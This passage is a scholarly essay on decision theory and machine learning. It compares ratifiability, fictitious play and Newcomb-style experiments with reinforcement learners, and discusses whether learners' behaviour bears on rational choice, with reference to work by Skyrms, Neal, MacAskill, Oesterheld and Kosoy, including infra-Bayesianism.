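Skyrms's 1990 paper also contains what he calls the ratifiability lemma, a result close to Theorem 2. Suppose an agent knows that she will receive some information, update on it and then do the act with the highest expected utility. If she also knows which act each possible piece of information would lead her to, including how she would break ties, she can be sure in advance that her act will be ratifiable.

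This is because A has the highest expected utility given any piece of information that would lead her to do A. So A also has the highest expected utility if she learns that one of these pieces of information is true but not which one. Learning that is the same as learning that she will do A, so A is best given that she does it. In Newcomb's problem, such an agent must be certain from the start that she will take both boxes.

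Theorem 2 has the same two ingredients. The learner's greed corresponds to the agent's knowledge that she will maximise, and the accuracy of its estimates corresponds to her knowledge of what she will do. Skyrms assumed that the agent knew herself, and Bell and colleagues added a proof that ordinary update rules produce accurate estimates by trial and error.

AI-safety theorists had also discussed this idea earlier. A 2017 post on the Alignment Forum, an AI-safety research website, proposed that an artificial agent should first update on its own choice and then check that no other action would have better causal consequences. The post's author recognised this as Jeffrey's ratifiability and cited Skyrms. If no single action passes the check, the agent should choose a mixture of actions, and the author cited Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that a suitable mixture exists. Bell and colleagues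 relied on the same theorem four years later.

The 2017 post also came close to the two-boxing result. It described an EDT agent that knows its own policy and occasionally acts at random. Since the agent already knows the policy, it can learn only the outcome of the random draw from its action. If the predictor can't foresee the draw, the agent learns nothing about the opaque box and takes both boxes. This is the version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor reads only the policy, and value-based learners two-box in that version.

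### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, each player makes whichever move is best against the frequencies of the other's past moves. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon 2026) points out that a player only needs to track the payoffs of their own actions. This makes the procedure look a lot like value-based learning. The main difference is that a fictitious player updates the payoff totals for every action after each round, including the ones not taken.

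If the frequencies settle, they settle on a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's. The reasoning is nearly the same as for Theorem 2. If the frequencies had settled while one player was still making a move that was not a best reply, that player would eventually see this from the other's record and drop the move, and its share of the rounds would shrink towards zero. Bell and colleagues credit the result to a 1998 textbook by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine and discuss the parallel themselves. They also note that if the opponent in a symmetric game follows the learner's own policy, that policy is ratifiable exactly when it forms a Nash equilibrium with itself.

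Game theorists also knew that the frequencies may never settle. Shapley's *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964) gave an example with three moves for each player and three possible outcomes. The first player ranks the outcomes A, B, C from best to worst, and the second ranks them B, A, C.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | A | C | B |
| Row 2 | B | A | C |
| Row 3 | C | B | A |

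Suppose the players start at row 1 and column 1, with outcome A. The second player prefers B and eventually moves to column 3. The first player then wants A back and moves to row 3. There the second player can get B from column 2, the first player follows to row 2, and the cycle continues. Each player responds to the whole history, so each switch takes longer as the history grows. In the only equilibrium, both players mix their moves evenly, but the frequencies of their moves circle it without converging. Bell and colleagues' ε-greedy learners behaved similarly in loss-averse rock-paper-scissors.

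According to the abstract of a later paper, *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play*, fictitious play cannot in general converge cyclically to a mixed equilibrium in which both players use more than two moves. *Strong Convergence to Mixed Equilibria in Fictitious Play* (2015) describes a common pattern in which the players' strategies keep cycling but their average frequencies reach equilibrium. Bell and colleagues' frequency theorems rest on the same distinction. Moon lists the main types of game in which convergence is certain, including all zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. But a zero-sum game can have a range of equilibria, such as every probability from 1/4 to 3/4, and Moon proved that in some of these games the frequencies approach the range without settling at one point in it.

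### Two experiments with predictable results

Some experiments could hardly have come out differently. In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, Dominik Meyer, Johannes Feldmaier and Hao Shen imagine two underwater robots at an oil field with two leaks. In their Newcomb version, a robot decides whether to repair a leak, and its payoff depends on what its partner was predicted to do:

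| | Repair | Don't repair |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction: partner repairs | −2,000 | −1,000 |
| Prediction: partner doesn't repair | −4,000 | −3,000 |

Not repairing is better by 1,000 in either row, as two-boxing is in Newcomb's problem. But the prediction matches the robot's own choice with a fixed probability p, which gives these expected payoffs:

- Repair: −2,000p − 4,000(1 − p) = −4,000 + 2,000p
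- Don't repair: −3,000p − 1,000(1 − p) = −1,000 − 2,000p

They are equal at p = 0.75, and above that repairing is better.

The researchers ran two learners for 10,000 steps each and averaged the results over 50 runs. One used SARSA, a standard update rule, and the other kept plain averages. Both learned to repair when p was high and not to repair when it was low. When p was around 0.75, the SARSA learner chose at random, as expected when the two actions have about the same average reward. With p fixed, each action has its own average reward, and the researchers themselves treat the problem as a choice between two slot machines. A learner that keeps trying both will find the better one. The payoff table already determines which action is better for each p, so the experiment shows only that the programs worked.

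The same paper includes a prisoner's dilemma between two learning robots. Both robots learned not to repair when each received only its own payoff, and to repair when each received the sum of the two payoffs. One could also predict both results by arithmetic, because repairing always lowers a robot's own payoff by 1,000 and raises the total by 1,000.

Aryal and colleagues' Newcomb experiment left even less to find out, since their agent had nothing to learn. The payoffs alone fix the accuracy at which it switches from two boxes to one, even if it may mix the two. Write a for the predictor's accuracy and p for the agent's probability of one-boxing. In their set-up, she predicts one-boxing with probability p(2a − 1) + (1 − a). The opaque box holds 10 if she does, so it contributes 10 times that probability to the average reward. The transparent box holds 1, so it contributes 1 − p:

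average reward = 10 × [p(2a − 1) + (1 − a)] + (1 − p) = 11 − 10a + p(20a − 11)

The best policy depends on the sign of 20a − 11. If it is positive, the agent should maximize p by always taking one box, and if it is negative, the agent should always take both. The switch comes at a = 0.55, where every value of p gives an average of 5.5. The agent's choices matched this calculation. Infra-Bayesian agents rank policies by their worst case, but this agent knew its environment exactly, so there was only one case to consider. The test serves the purpose Aryal and colleagues give it, which is to help validate their implementation.

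The two papers show that "theory predicted it" needs a qualification, because which theory is relevant depends on the predictor. Meyer and colleagues' learners follow EDT, whereas Skyrms's deliberator would refuse to repair however accurate the prediction was, because refusing always looks better by 1,000 given her beliefs at the time. The learner and the deliberator also differ in Asymmetric Death in Damascus. If Death always foresees the act itself, a learner gets 5 every time it goes to Aleppo and 0 every time it stays, so it learns always to go. The deliberator still settles at 2/3. Existing theory could predict the learners' behaviour in each case, but only after someone had worked out whether the rewards depended on the act or the policy, a distinction Bell and colleagues made explicit for learning programs.

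### What the earlier theory lacked

Bell and colleagues accept much of this. They conclude that established ideas from decision theory can describe how ordinary learning programs behave, and they don't claim to have refuted any of those ideas. But some of their results have no exact precedent, and these results differ in how much they matter outside machine learning.

The theorems about long-run frequencies are new, and a forecast based on fictitious play would have been wrong. If Asymmetric Death in Damascus is a zero-sum game in which Death tries to minimise the man's payoff, its only equilibrium has the man going to Aleppo with probability 2/3, so under fictitious play he would go there in two-thirds of the rounds. An ε-greedy learner that explores in the usual way goes there in nearly every round, if its frequencies settle at all. The difference arises because a fictitious opponent reacts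 to the man's whole record, whereas Bell and colleagues' Death reads his current policy, which is almost deterministic. The theorems add to the theory of learning but have little bearing on decision theory, because an agent who chooses once has no long-run frequencies, and an agent who understood the problem would not restrict herself to nearly deterministic policies.

The cooling-rate threshold also belongs to learning theory. It seems to depend on random errors in the learner's estimates, which a deliberator who calculates her expected utilities exactly doesn't make. The general lesson that an agent who adjusts too quickly may never settle could already be drawn from Skyrms's rule. With k = 1 and a starting point of 50%, the man jumps to 78%, then back to 34%, and soon alternates between about 24% and 87%. In this problem the rule settles at 2/3 only if k is above 4/3. Game theorists had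 also found that convergence can depend on details of the learning rule. Foster and Young, in *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, showed by example that fictitious play can fail to converge even when both players want to coordinate. Players who eventually forget the past and sometimes act at random do better.

Bell and colleagues' framework also covers environments that don't respond rationally, such as human drivers who misjudge the small risk of a crash. This distinguishes it from game theory, but not from decision theory. Newcomb's predictor has no payoffs to maximise. In Skyrms's model, the agent's beliefs about the world can respond to her leanings in any continuous way, so she can allow for irrational drivers as easily as rational ones.

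The figure of 2/3 is harder to interpret. A softmax learner uses it as a probability when it picks its action at random. In Skyrms's version of the problem, the agent can't randomise, no act is ratifiable, and the 2/3 is her degree of belief that she will do act 1. Joyce holds that an agent in this state is torn between acts that look equally good and may rationally do either. He reads the probabilities as the strength of her motives. The simulations confirmed the arithmetic behind the 2/3, but they could not test Joyce's claim that the agent may rationally do either act.

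Joyce also discusses a case in which the theory doesn't settle on one number. You can shoot at a tyrant, which is worth 10 if you hit him and −10 if you miss, or do nothing, which is worth 0. Some people have a brain lesion that makes them miss. You think there is a 30% chance that you are one of them. Of those with the lesion, 70% shoot, compared with 10% of everyone else. Shooting and refraining look equally good when the chance that you have the lesion is one half, so that is where deliberation ends. But the probability of shooting at that point depends on what you hold fixed along the way:

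- If you keep your estimate of how likely shooters and non-shooters are to have the lesion, you end up 60% likely to shoot.
- If you keep your estimate of how likely people with and without the lesion are to shoot, you end up 40% likely to shoot.

Joyce leans towards the second answer but says he has no principled argument against the first. A learning experiment would not have helped him, because the programmer would first have to decide how the lesion affects the learner's actions, which is the point in dispute.

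Of the new results, the Repellor Problem has the best claim to matter for decision theory, because it affects deliberators as well as learners. Near the even mixture, the rewards favour whichever act is already the most likely. In the earlier numerical example, only that act beats the status quo, so any rule that seeks the good makes it more likely still. The deliberator moves away from the only state in which she could rest, and more caution only slows her. Skyrms warned in 1990 that a short-sighted deliberator might never reach a decision in some "nasty cases", even when a ratifiable act exists, citing a shell game he had published in 1984. The Repellor Problem is therefore a new example of a known difficulty, though an unusually clear one, since its only ratifiable policy repels every learner and deliberator of these kinds.

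How much this matters depends on what the dynamics are for. In slides, Joyce calls talk of deliberation "a crutch" and holds that only the equilibrium counts. An agent who can work out that the even mixture is the only equilibrium could adopt it directly, so the Repellor Problem would not stop her. Pacuit gives the process more weight in describing Skyrms's model, calling an equilibrium "accessible" if an agent can converge to it from a state in which she has not yet ruled out any act, and asking whether this test can help to choose between equilibria. The Repellor Problem has only one equilibrium to choose, and a deliberator who does not start there will be driven away whenever she comes near it.

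## The view that learners' behaviour is no evidence about rational choice

If every value-based learner in the experiments had instead ended up taking one box, a philosopher who defends two-boxing could still have kept her view. She never claimed that two-boxers earn more, or that a program rewarded for its earnings would learn to take both boxes. She thinks the experiments answer a different question from hers, so it doesn't matter to her whether existing theory predicted their results.

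### The argument in three premises

Her argument runs as follows:

1. A decision theory states what an agent with given beliefs and goals ought to do in a particular decision.
2. The behaviour that a learner settles into is a fact about what an algorithm does when it meets a problem many times.
3. A fact about what an algorithm does has no bearing on what an agent ought to do, unless there is some further reason to think that the algorithm does what it ought.

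It follows that a learner's behaviour alone can neither refute a decision theory nor support one.

The first premise fits how decision theorists usually work. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, points out that decision theories are normally defined only for single decisions, whereas reinforcement learning usually involves a sequence of them. He leaves learning out of his analysis and assumes that the agent already has a model of the world. But he adds that the single decision can be the choice of a whole policy, so the premise doesn't restrict decision theory to single acts.

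The second premise matters because repetition can change the right answer. Suppose you play ten rounds, and the predictor fills box B whenever you took one box in the round before. Taking both boxes in round one gains you $1,000 but costs you $1,000,000 in round two. A CDT agent would therefore take one box in each of the first nine rounds and both in the last, so one-boxing in a repeated game is no objection to two-boxing in a single game.

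The learners in Bell and colleagues' one-state problems don't have this motive, because the discount factor is normally zero and so they give no weight to later rounds. But they also have no beliefs about a predictor. They have an estimate for each action, and they never consider the argument that the contents of the box are already fixed.

Philosophers apply the third premise to people as well as programs. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) describes a 1992 experiment in which the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choices. The program did not exist, but 65% of them took one box. Neal thinks that two-boxing is right in a case like this and treats the majority's choice as a mistake to explain. If human choices don't count as evidence for one-boxing, we would need some special reason to count a program's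 choices.

### Why neither side can claim the theorem

Both sides of the dispute over ratifiability seem able to cite the ratifiability theorem. Supporters can point out that learners that keep exploring can settle only on ratifiable policies, although nobody programmed them to. Critics can reply that this restriction halves the learner's income in Newcomb's problem, where the optimal policy is always to take one box.

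The supporter has to assume that whatever a learner settles on is rational, and this assumption has unacceptable consequences. If the predictor foresees acts instead of reading the policy, the same learner settles on one-boxing, which fails Skyrms's causal version of Jeffrey's ratifiability test. The supporter would also have to say that mixing the three moves evenly is rational in loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, even though it is the worst policy in that game.

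The critic has to assume that the rational policy is the one with the highest average reward. But then she doesn't need the learner, because the payoffs alone show that always taking one box has the highest average reward. A two-boxer rejects the critic's assumption, and the theorem gives the two-boxer no new reason to accept it.

Bell and colleagues take no side on whether rationality requires ratifiability, a question they report philosophers still disagree about. They conclude only that the learners' behaviour is "not always desirable". They judge it by expected reward, the natural standard for somebody designing a learner.

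### Neal's human participants

In August 2026, Radford Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, published an analysis listing 13 conditions for a genuine Newcomb problem, which he considers largely uncontroversial. Among other things, the participants must be human, know how the set-up works and have plenty of time to think. Only the money from a single episode can matter, so that nobody has a motive to influence later predictions. He thinks this probably means that no one can take part twice. These conditions exclude learning experiments by definition.

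Neal also sets aside the kind of predictor that Bell and colleagues studied. In a footnote he mentions a version from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in which an agent takes one box with probability p and the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p. EDT and CDT still disagree there, since EDT favours p = 1 and CDT favours p = 0. But if the agent chooses by tossing a fair coin, the prediction will be right only half the time, and Neal does not pursue the case.

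Neal concentrates on predictors who could exist, such as one who sorts people by ordinary facts like where they were born and whether they have studied philosophy. Suppose that 5% of people in one group take one box, that 55% do in another, and that the first group makes up 80% of the population and the second 20%. The predictor expects one-boxing from everyone in the smaller group and from a random 13.9% of the larger group. She is then right about 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers, well above the 50.05% at which EDT begins to favour one box. Neal argues that you should still take both boxes, because your choice is evidence about the box only through background influences you share with other people, as smokers share a lesion in the smoking case.

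He reaches the opposite answer for a predictor who is almost never wrong. He thinks she could be that accurate only by simulating your thoughts in detail, and he assumes that such a simulation would be conscious. So you can't tell whether you are the real participant or the simulation. If you are real, taking one box loses you $1,000. If you are the simulation, taking one box puts $1,000,000 in the real participant's box. At even odds the expected gain is $499,500, so a CDT agent who cares about the real participant takes one box.

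A value-based learner would probably agree with Neal in both cases. If the predictor bases her prediction only on the learner's category, she fills the box equally often whatever the learner does, and taking both boxes always earns $1,000 more. If she runs an exact copy of the program, including its random numbers, she foresees every act, and taking one box earns more. But anyone who has ruled out learners as evidence can't cite this agreement as support.

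Neal's definition doesn't settle whether the experiments are relevant. He can reserve the name "Newcomb's problem" for human beings, but CDT and EDT are meant to apply to any agent with beliefs and goals. He says it is unclear whether an AI should choose differently from a person, partly because nobody knows whether a program and its exact duplicate would be one conscious being or two. That uncertainty matters for an agent wondering whether it is a simulation, but not for a learner that compares two numbers. The condition about later episodes doesn't exclude a learner with a discount factor of zero, because such a learner has no incentive to influence later predictions. The better reason for excluding these learners is that they lack information about the situation they are in, but that would equally exclude a human participant who was told nothing.

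### Rational acts and agents worth building

Philosophers and supporters of FDT have argued about what a decision theory should assess. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, distinguishes a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure. In chess, checkmate determines who has won, but a player who wants to win follows rules of thumb, such as keeping the queen back early. Similarly, a theory can give the correct standard for acts without being a good set of instructions. MacAskill complains that he can't tell whether FDT is supposed to assess acts, agents or procedures.

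In MacAskill's "Bomb" case, you must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases simulated you long ago and put the bomb in Left only if she expected you to take Right. She left a note telling you that she expected you to take Right. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice can't affect anyone else or any later prediction. An FDT agent takes Left, because if the agent's decision procedure chose Left, the simulation would almost certainly have chosen it too, and there would be no bomb. MacAskill replies that when you know what each act will bring, you should choose the one with the better result.

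A learner that valued whole policies would take Left, as the FDT agent does, if it could survive to play again. Always taking Right costs $100 a round, while always taking Left costs no money but burns the learner to death in about one round in 10^24. Left therefore does better on average unless burning to death is worse than losing $10^26. But almost all the rounds in that average have no bomb, and MacAskill's objection concerns the round in which you can see one.

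Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, separates the question of which acts are rational from the question of which kind of agent it is better to be or to build. He had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and later published his objections. He accepts that being irrational can benefit an agent. For example, a blackmailer will leave you alone if she knows you would refuse to pay, even when refusing would ruin you. But once she has made her threat, Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay a dollar to avoid ruin. An engineer might still prefer to build an agent that refuses, if the agent's reputation would prevent enough threats.

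| Problem | What a CDT agent does once she is in it | What a designer might prefer to build |
|---|---|---|
| Both boxes are transparent and full | Takes both and gets an extra $1,000 | An agent that leaves the $1,000, because it usually finds the million |
| Blackmail | Pays | An agent that blackmailers know will refuse |
| Bomb | Takes Right and pays $100 | An agent that takes Left, because it almost never meets a bomb |

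Even under CDT, the best agent to build can differ from the agent that chooses rationally, because building an agent is an act with its own consequences. If the predictor will examine the machine after it is built, a designer who follows CDT should build a one-boxer, because doing so causes the predictor to expect one-boxing. Oesterheld points out more generally that the right theory for us might not be the one we want to put into an AI. He also notes that other researchers have argued that both EDT and CDT agents would choose to modify themselves to follow slightly different theories.

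Yudkowsky and Soares recommend FDT because its agents achieve more utility. They take facts about which agents do best to settle which acts are rational. A supporter of FDT can defend this step by saying that a theory must be defective if it tells its own followers to abandon it. MacAskill and Schwarz can reply that a true standard may be a bad guide. MacAskill's example is utilitarianism, since people who become convinced of it may end up doing less good, perhaps because others stop trusting them. The disagreement is therefore about whether success across situations makes an act rational, which an experiment that measures success can't resolve.

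### What designers can take from the experiments

Someone who holds that learners' behaviour is no evidence about which acts are rational can still accept it as evidence about which agents to build. If a norm is meant for artificial agents, it seems fair to judge it by what happens when someone builds it into them. Aryal and colleagues use Bell and colleagues' theorem as a reason to design agents that evaluate policies more directly instead of learning only the values of actions. A two-boxer can accept this design advice without changing her view of Newcomb's problem.

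A related objection to the irrelevance argument is that a rule no learner can reach is poor advice. Telling a designer that her program should always take one box doesn't help her if the program keeps exploring action values in front of a predictor who reads its policy. But the theorem covers only certain learners. The designer could have the program learn the values of policies, or write one-boxing into the code. An unreachable policy can also be useful as a standard. In the example where the learner can settle only on a policy worth −24, the designer needs to know that a policy worth about 0.5 exists before she can see how badly the learner is doing. The objection therefore counts against recommending a procedure that can't be carried out, but it doesn't show that the standard is wrong.

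Even for designers, good behaviour doesn't reveal which decision theory an agent follows. Schwarz says he would build a CDT agent that cares about others. Take two identical prisoners who each get 1 year if both stay silent and 5 if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets 10 years. Suppose each prisoner wants to minimise their combined sentence. If her twin stays silent, they serve 2 years in all if she does too and 10 if she confesses. If her twin confesses, they serve 10 either way. She can therefore stay silent without giving up CDT. Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen drew a similar lesson from their robots in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*. They concluded that the agent's decision depends most on what the designer rewards and how.

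Oesterheld shows that an agent's choices can even reflect a decision theory used to calculate its reward. He considers an agent that wants a high score from an overseer. In a Newcomb problem with a 90% predictor, the overseer might see only the agent's choice and award the payoff she expects given that choice, which is 900,000 for one box and 101,000 for two. The agent's choice causes its score, so even a CDT agent takes one box. If the overseer instead calculates the expected payoff as a causal decision theorist, two boxes score 1,000 more than one, and even an EDT agent takes both. If she bases the score on the money she sees the agent receive, the choice depends on the agent's own theory. An experimenter who saw only the choices could easily attribute the overseer's theory to the agent.

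### Findings that could matter

A defender of this view can still accept experiments that test the factual claims in a philosopher's argument. Neal's argument requires that a predictor using categories can be right more than 50.05% of the time. He admits that this might fail, because people who hear that the predictor is 70% accurate might behave so that she reaches only 65%, people who hear 65% might let her reach only 60%, and so on down to chance. He thinks this unlikely but calls it an empirical question. If an experiment found this pattern in every population, his realistic version of the problem could not occur.

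Claims about deliberation can also be partly factual. If a philosopher says that a certain way of revising one's inclinations always leads to a decision, a simulation in which it never does gives her a reason to check the mathematics. Refuting the claim would still take a proof, but the simulation would help her find it.

Experiments can also weaken an intuition by explaining where it comes from. Shafir and Tversky found that some people cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma when they don't know what the other player has done, although they would defect if they knew, whichever choice it was. Neal uses this to argue that the attraction of one-boxing may come from confusion about uncertainty. A learning experiment could support a similar explanation if learners that had often faced predictors who foresaw their acts kept taking one box in a single case where the prediction no longer depended on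 them. If psychologists then found that people acquire the one-boxing intuition in the same way, a two-boxer could argue that it is a habit from repeated dealings and carries little weight in a single choice. She would use the learners to explain a belief about rationality, without treating their choices as rational.

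## The view that learning has become part of decision theory for artificial agents

The argument that learners' behaviour is no evidence about rational choice assumes an agent who already has beliefs about the predictor. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI-alignment researcher, objected to that assumption in an August 2019 comment under *Formalising decision theory is hard* (Finnveden 2019). She thought that academic philosophers and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute both mistakenly assumed that an agent first gets a model of the world and then uses a decision theory to act on it. But realistic agents have to learn everything they know, including that the predictor is reliable. Kosoy argued that a type of model means nothing without a method for learning models of that type, so a theory of choice has to include the learning.

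Another commenter, Chris Leong, replied that people can use a simplification without believing it. Calculus treats space as infinitely divisible, and its formula for the volume of a sphere works even if space isn't. Philosophers could likewise separate learning from choosing as an approximation. This defence is fair as long as the approximation gives consistent answers, but in some problems it doesn't.

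### What theorists expected of learners in 2019

Kosoy expected any reinforcement learner that faced Newcomb's problem repeatedly to end up taking one box, because one-boxing earns more. She thought such a learner looks like a CDT agent, since its model gives its own actions no causes. But the causal links it learns need not be physical. Because money turns up when it takes one box, its model comes to treat one-boxing as the cause of the money being there. Lukas Finnveden, who had written the post, agreed about the outcome but described it differently. He thought that learners without a model of the world learn the behaviour EDT recommends in most or all situations, and he attributed the same opinion to Oesterheld.

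Kosoy and Finnveden were both right about a predictor who foresees acts. Two years later Bell and colleagues, including Oesterheld, proved that a value-based learner that keeps exploring cannot settle on one box when the predictor knows only its policy. Kosoy's claim about "any" learner was therefore too strong, but she had identified the difficulty later in the same discussion, when she described a predictor who responds to the probability of a choice and said that an agent would find it hard to discover this from experience. Finnveden's claim holds up better, because an EDT agent that knows its own policy and acts partly at random also two-boxes against such a predictor.

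Abram Demski, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked what happens when the agent has little reason to care about later rounds. Kosoy answered that it should then take both boxes, since it prefers a gain now to larger gains later. Demski disagreed, arguing that even in the last Newcomb-like problem an agent will ever face, a predictable one-boxer ends up richer, and the two-boxer can regret not being one. He wanted a definition of regret that would let a learner act on this. Citing Skyrms's account of deliberation, he suggested that an agent could learn, by practising on smaller problems, to settle its decision early, while even a slow predictor can still follow its reasoning. Kosoy found this fairly reasonable and sketched how her own kind of learner might do it. Both argued from theory and invented cases throughout.

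### Programs that bid for control

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, start from a problem in which the usual approach contradicts itself. They call it the Simplified Adversarial Offer. An artificial agent has two options:

- a₀ pays 1/2 for certain.
- a₁ pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this very problem, chooses a₀, and pays 0 otherwise.

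Standard decision theory assumes that a rational agent knows every truth of logic and mathematics. A deterministic agent would therefore know what its own program will output. Suppose it must choose between a₀, which pays something between 0 and 1, and a₁, which pays 1 if the program outputs a₀ and 0 if it outputs a₁. If the agent knows it will output a₀, it should choose a₁, and if it knows it will output a₁, it should choose a₀. No agent can know the value of both options here and also choose the better one. The assumption also leads to useless advice about hard calculations. If an agent is offered either 0.6 for certain or the value of the 10^100th binary digit of π, the theory tells it to work out the digit, which no computer is likely to manage. Taking the 0.6 seems sensible, but the theory cannot recommend doing so without knowing the digit.

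Oesterheld and his co-authors respond by defining rationality for an agent that faces a long sequence of decision problems. In each round the agent picks an option, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory assigns no reward to the options the agent didn't take. It does assume a set of "hypotheses", which are programs that recommend an option in each round and promise a certain reward for it. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

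1. In the long run, its estimates are no higher on average than the rewards it gets.
2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by doing what it recommends. The agent may go on rejecting it only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

The agent can therefore ignore an attractive promise only after repeated trials in which the promise failed.

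To prove that such agents exist, Oesterheld and his co-authors construct one that runs an auction among hypotheses. In every round, each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or its whole account balance if that is less. The agent adopts the highest bidder's recommendation as its choice and the winning bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and keeps whatever reward follows. Every hypothesis also receives allowances that shrink towards zero but add up to infinity, so a bankrupt hypothesis can always save up for another attempt.

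Suppose only two hypotheses compete in the Simplified Adversarial Offer. One recommends a₀ and promises 1/2, and the other recommends a₁ and promises 1. Whenever the a₁ hypothesis wins the auction, it loses its entire bid, because a₁ pays nothing when the agent's program chooses it. The a₀ hypothesis pays 1/2 and gets 1/2 back, so it never loses money. If each hypothesis gets an allowance of 1/n in round n, and the a₁ hypothesis goes broke in round 100, it can outbid its rival again at about round 165, then at about rounds 272 and 448. Each wait is roughly 65% longer than the one before, so the share of rounds in which the agent takes a₀ approaches 100%.

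The conclusion holds for all such agents, not only those built with the auction. Theorem 3 in the paper covers sequences in which the agent can quickly identify an option that yields at least some known reward L whenever the agent takes it. In the long run, the agent's average reward must be at least L. A hypothesis that always recommends this option and promises L is right whenever the agent follows it, so the agent can reject it only finitely many times. After the last rejection, the agent's estimates are never below L, and since the agent must not overestimate, its long-run average reward cannot be below L either.

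Newcomb's problem is a special case. Dividing the payoffs by $1,001,000 puts them between 0 and 1. If the predictor is always right, one-boxing always pays 0.999 and two-boxing always pays 0.001. By Theorem 3 the agent must average at least 0.999, so it has to take one box in nearly every round. A companion theorem covers options whose payoffs are random, or look random to anyone with the agent's computing power. With a 99% accurate predictor whose errors look random, it guarantees an average of at least 0.989, which again requires one-boxing.

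This doesn't contradict the theorem about value-based learners. The agent built from the auction is deterministic, so a predictor who reads its policy also knows its act. If the agent chose its actions at random and the predictor saw only the probabilities, she might expect it to take two boxes in a round when it took only one, and it would find that box empty. One-boxing would then no longer guarantee 0.999, and Theorem 3 would not apply.

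The result does not refute two-boxing either. A CDT agent takes both boxes because she compares her reward with what the other option would have paid, given what was already in the boxes. Oesterheld and his co-authors deliberately leave out what the other option would have paid. Learning theorists usually include it, and measure a learner by its "regret", the difference between what it earned and what a better option would have earned in the same rounds. In Newcomb's problem, a one-boxer has a regret of $1,000 in every round and a two-boxer has none, although the two-boxer is far poorer. Oesterheld and his co-authors reject regret as a test of rationality partly because minimising it can mean minimising what the agent actually gets. The two-boxer will say that this repeats the old argument that one-boxers end up richer, and she has a point. The theory does add a procedure, in which the agent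 relies on each program's record and needs no conditional probabilities. As far as Oesterheld and his co-authors know, decision theorists had never given a formal account of where an EDT agent gets those probabilities in such problems.

The theory has limits that its authors acknowledge. It describes behaviour only in the long run and cannot guide a single decision. An agent that tests every hypothesis within a given limit on computing time must itself exceed that limit, if only slightly. The theory also often allows several outcomes. In a prisoner's dilemma, two agents that use fictitious play must end up defecting, but two agents of the kind the theory describes can learn to cooperate, even though each cares only about the current round. They can also settle on almost any other pattern that gives each of them more than it could guarantee on its own, including patterns close to constant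 defection.

### Judging a policy by its worst case

Kosoy had started from a different problem. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, she explained that most reinforcement learning theory assumes that one of the learner's hypotheses describes the world exactly. But the real world is more complex than any model the learner could hold, so all its hypotheses are false. Learning theorists call this "non-realizability". It arises, for example, when the world contains a predictor that can simulate the agent, because the agent has no room for a complete model of something that contains a model of the agent.

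Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor, developed a theory for this situation called infra-Bayesianism. Diffractor's *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* gives the example of a long string of bits that is too complicated to predict, except that every second bit is 0. An agent can learn that regularity even if it never learns the rest. Its hypothesis is then the set of all probability distributions in which every second bit is 0. The agent assigns no probabilities to the distributions in this set. It rates each policy by the lowest expected reward the policy gets under any of them, and picks the policy with the highest rating.

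Aryal and colleagues illustrate the rule with two slot machines. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent doesn't know how the probabilities are set, and they may change every round. An ordinary Bayesian agent must first decide how likely each combination of probabilities is, and some of these assumptions would lead it to play the first machine. The infra-Bayesian agent compares the lowest probabilities, 0.3 and 0.4, and always plays the second machine.

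This rule suits an environment that reacts to the policy, because the imagined opponent who selects the worst case (Appel and Kosoy call him Murphy) also knows the policy. On its own, however, it gives the wrong answer in Newcomb's problem. The worst case for one-boxing is an empty box and no money at all, and the worst case for two-boxing is $1,000. Appel and Kosoy fix this with what they call the Nirvana trick. They stipulate that the agent receives an infinite reward if it ever does something other than what the predictor expected:

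| | The predictor expected one box | The predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | Infinite reward |
| The agent takes both boxes | Infinite reward | $1,000 |

Murphy wants the agent to do badly, so he always picks the case in which the prediction was right. The worst case is now $1,000,000 if the agent takes one box and $1,000 if it takes both, so it takes one.

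The infinite reward rules out random policies, because an agent that tossed a coin would have some chance of proving a definite prediction wrong, and any such chance has infinite expected value. Diffractor therefore treats the coin as part of the environment. The agent deterministically chooses which odds to request from a random-number generator, which may be biased, broken or open to inspection. The post lists an opponent who can read the odds but not the outcome, the same predictor that Bell and colleagues studied in a paper a year later.

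Infra-Bayesian agents do not simply follow EDT, as XOR blackmail shows. Suppose your house has a 1% chance of having termites, which would cause $1,000,000 of damage. A blackmailer knows whether you have termites and can foresee what you will do. He writes only if either you have no termites and will pay him $1,000, or you have termites and will not pay. Once the letter arrives, paying is evidence that you have no termites, so an EDT agent pays. But if your policy is to pay, you get the letter whenever you have no termites, and your average loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, compared with $10,000 if you always refuse.

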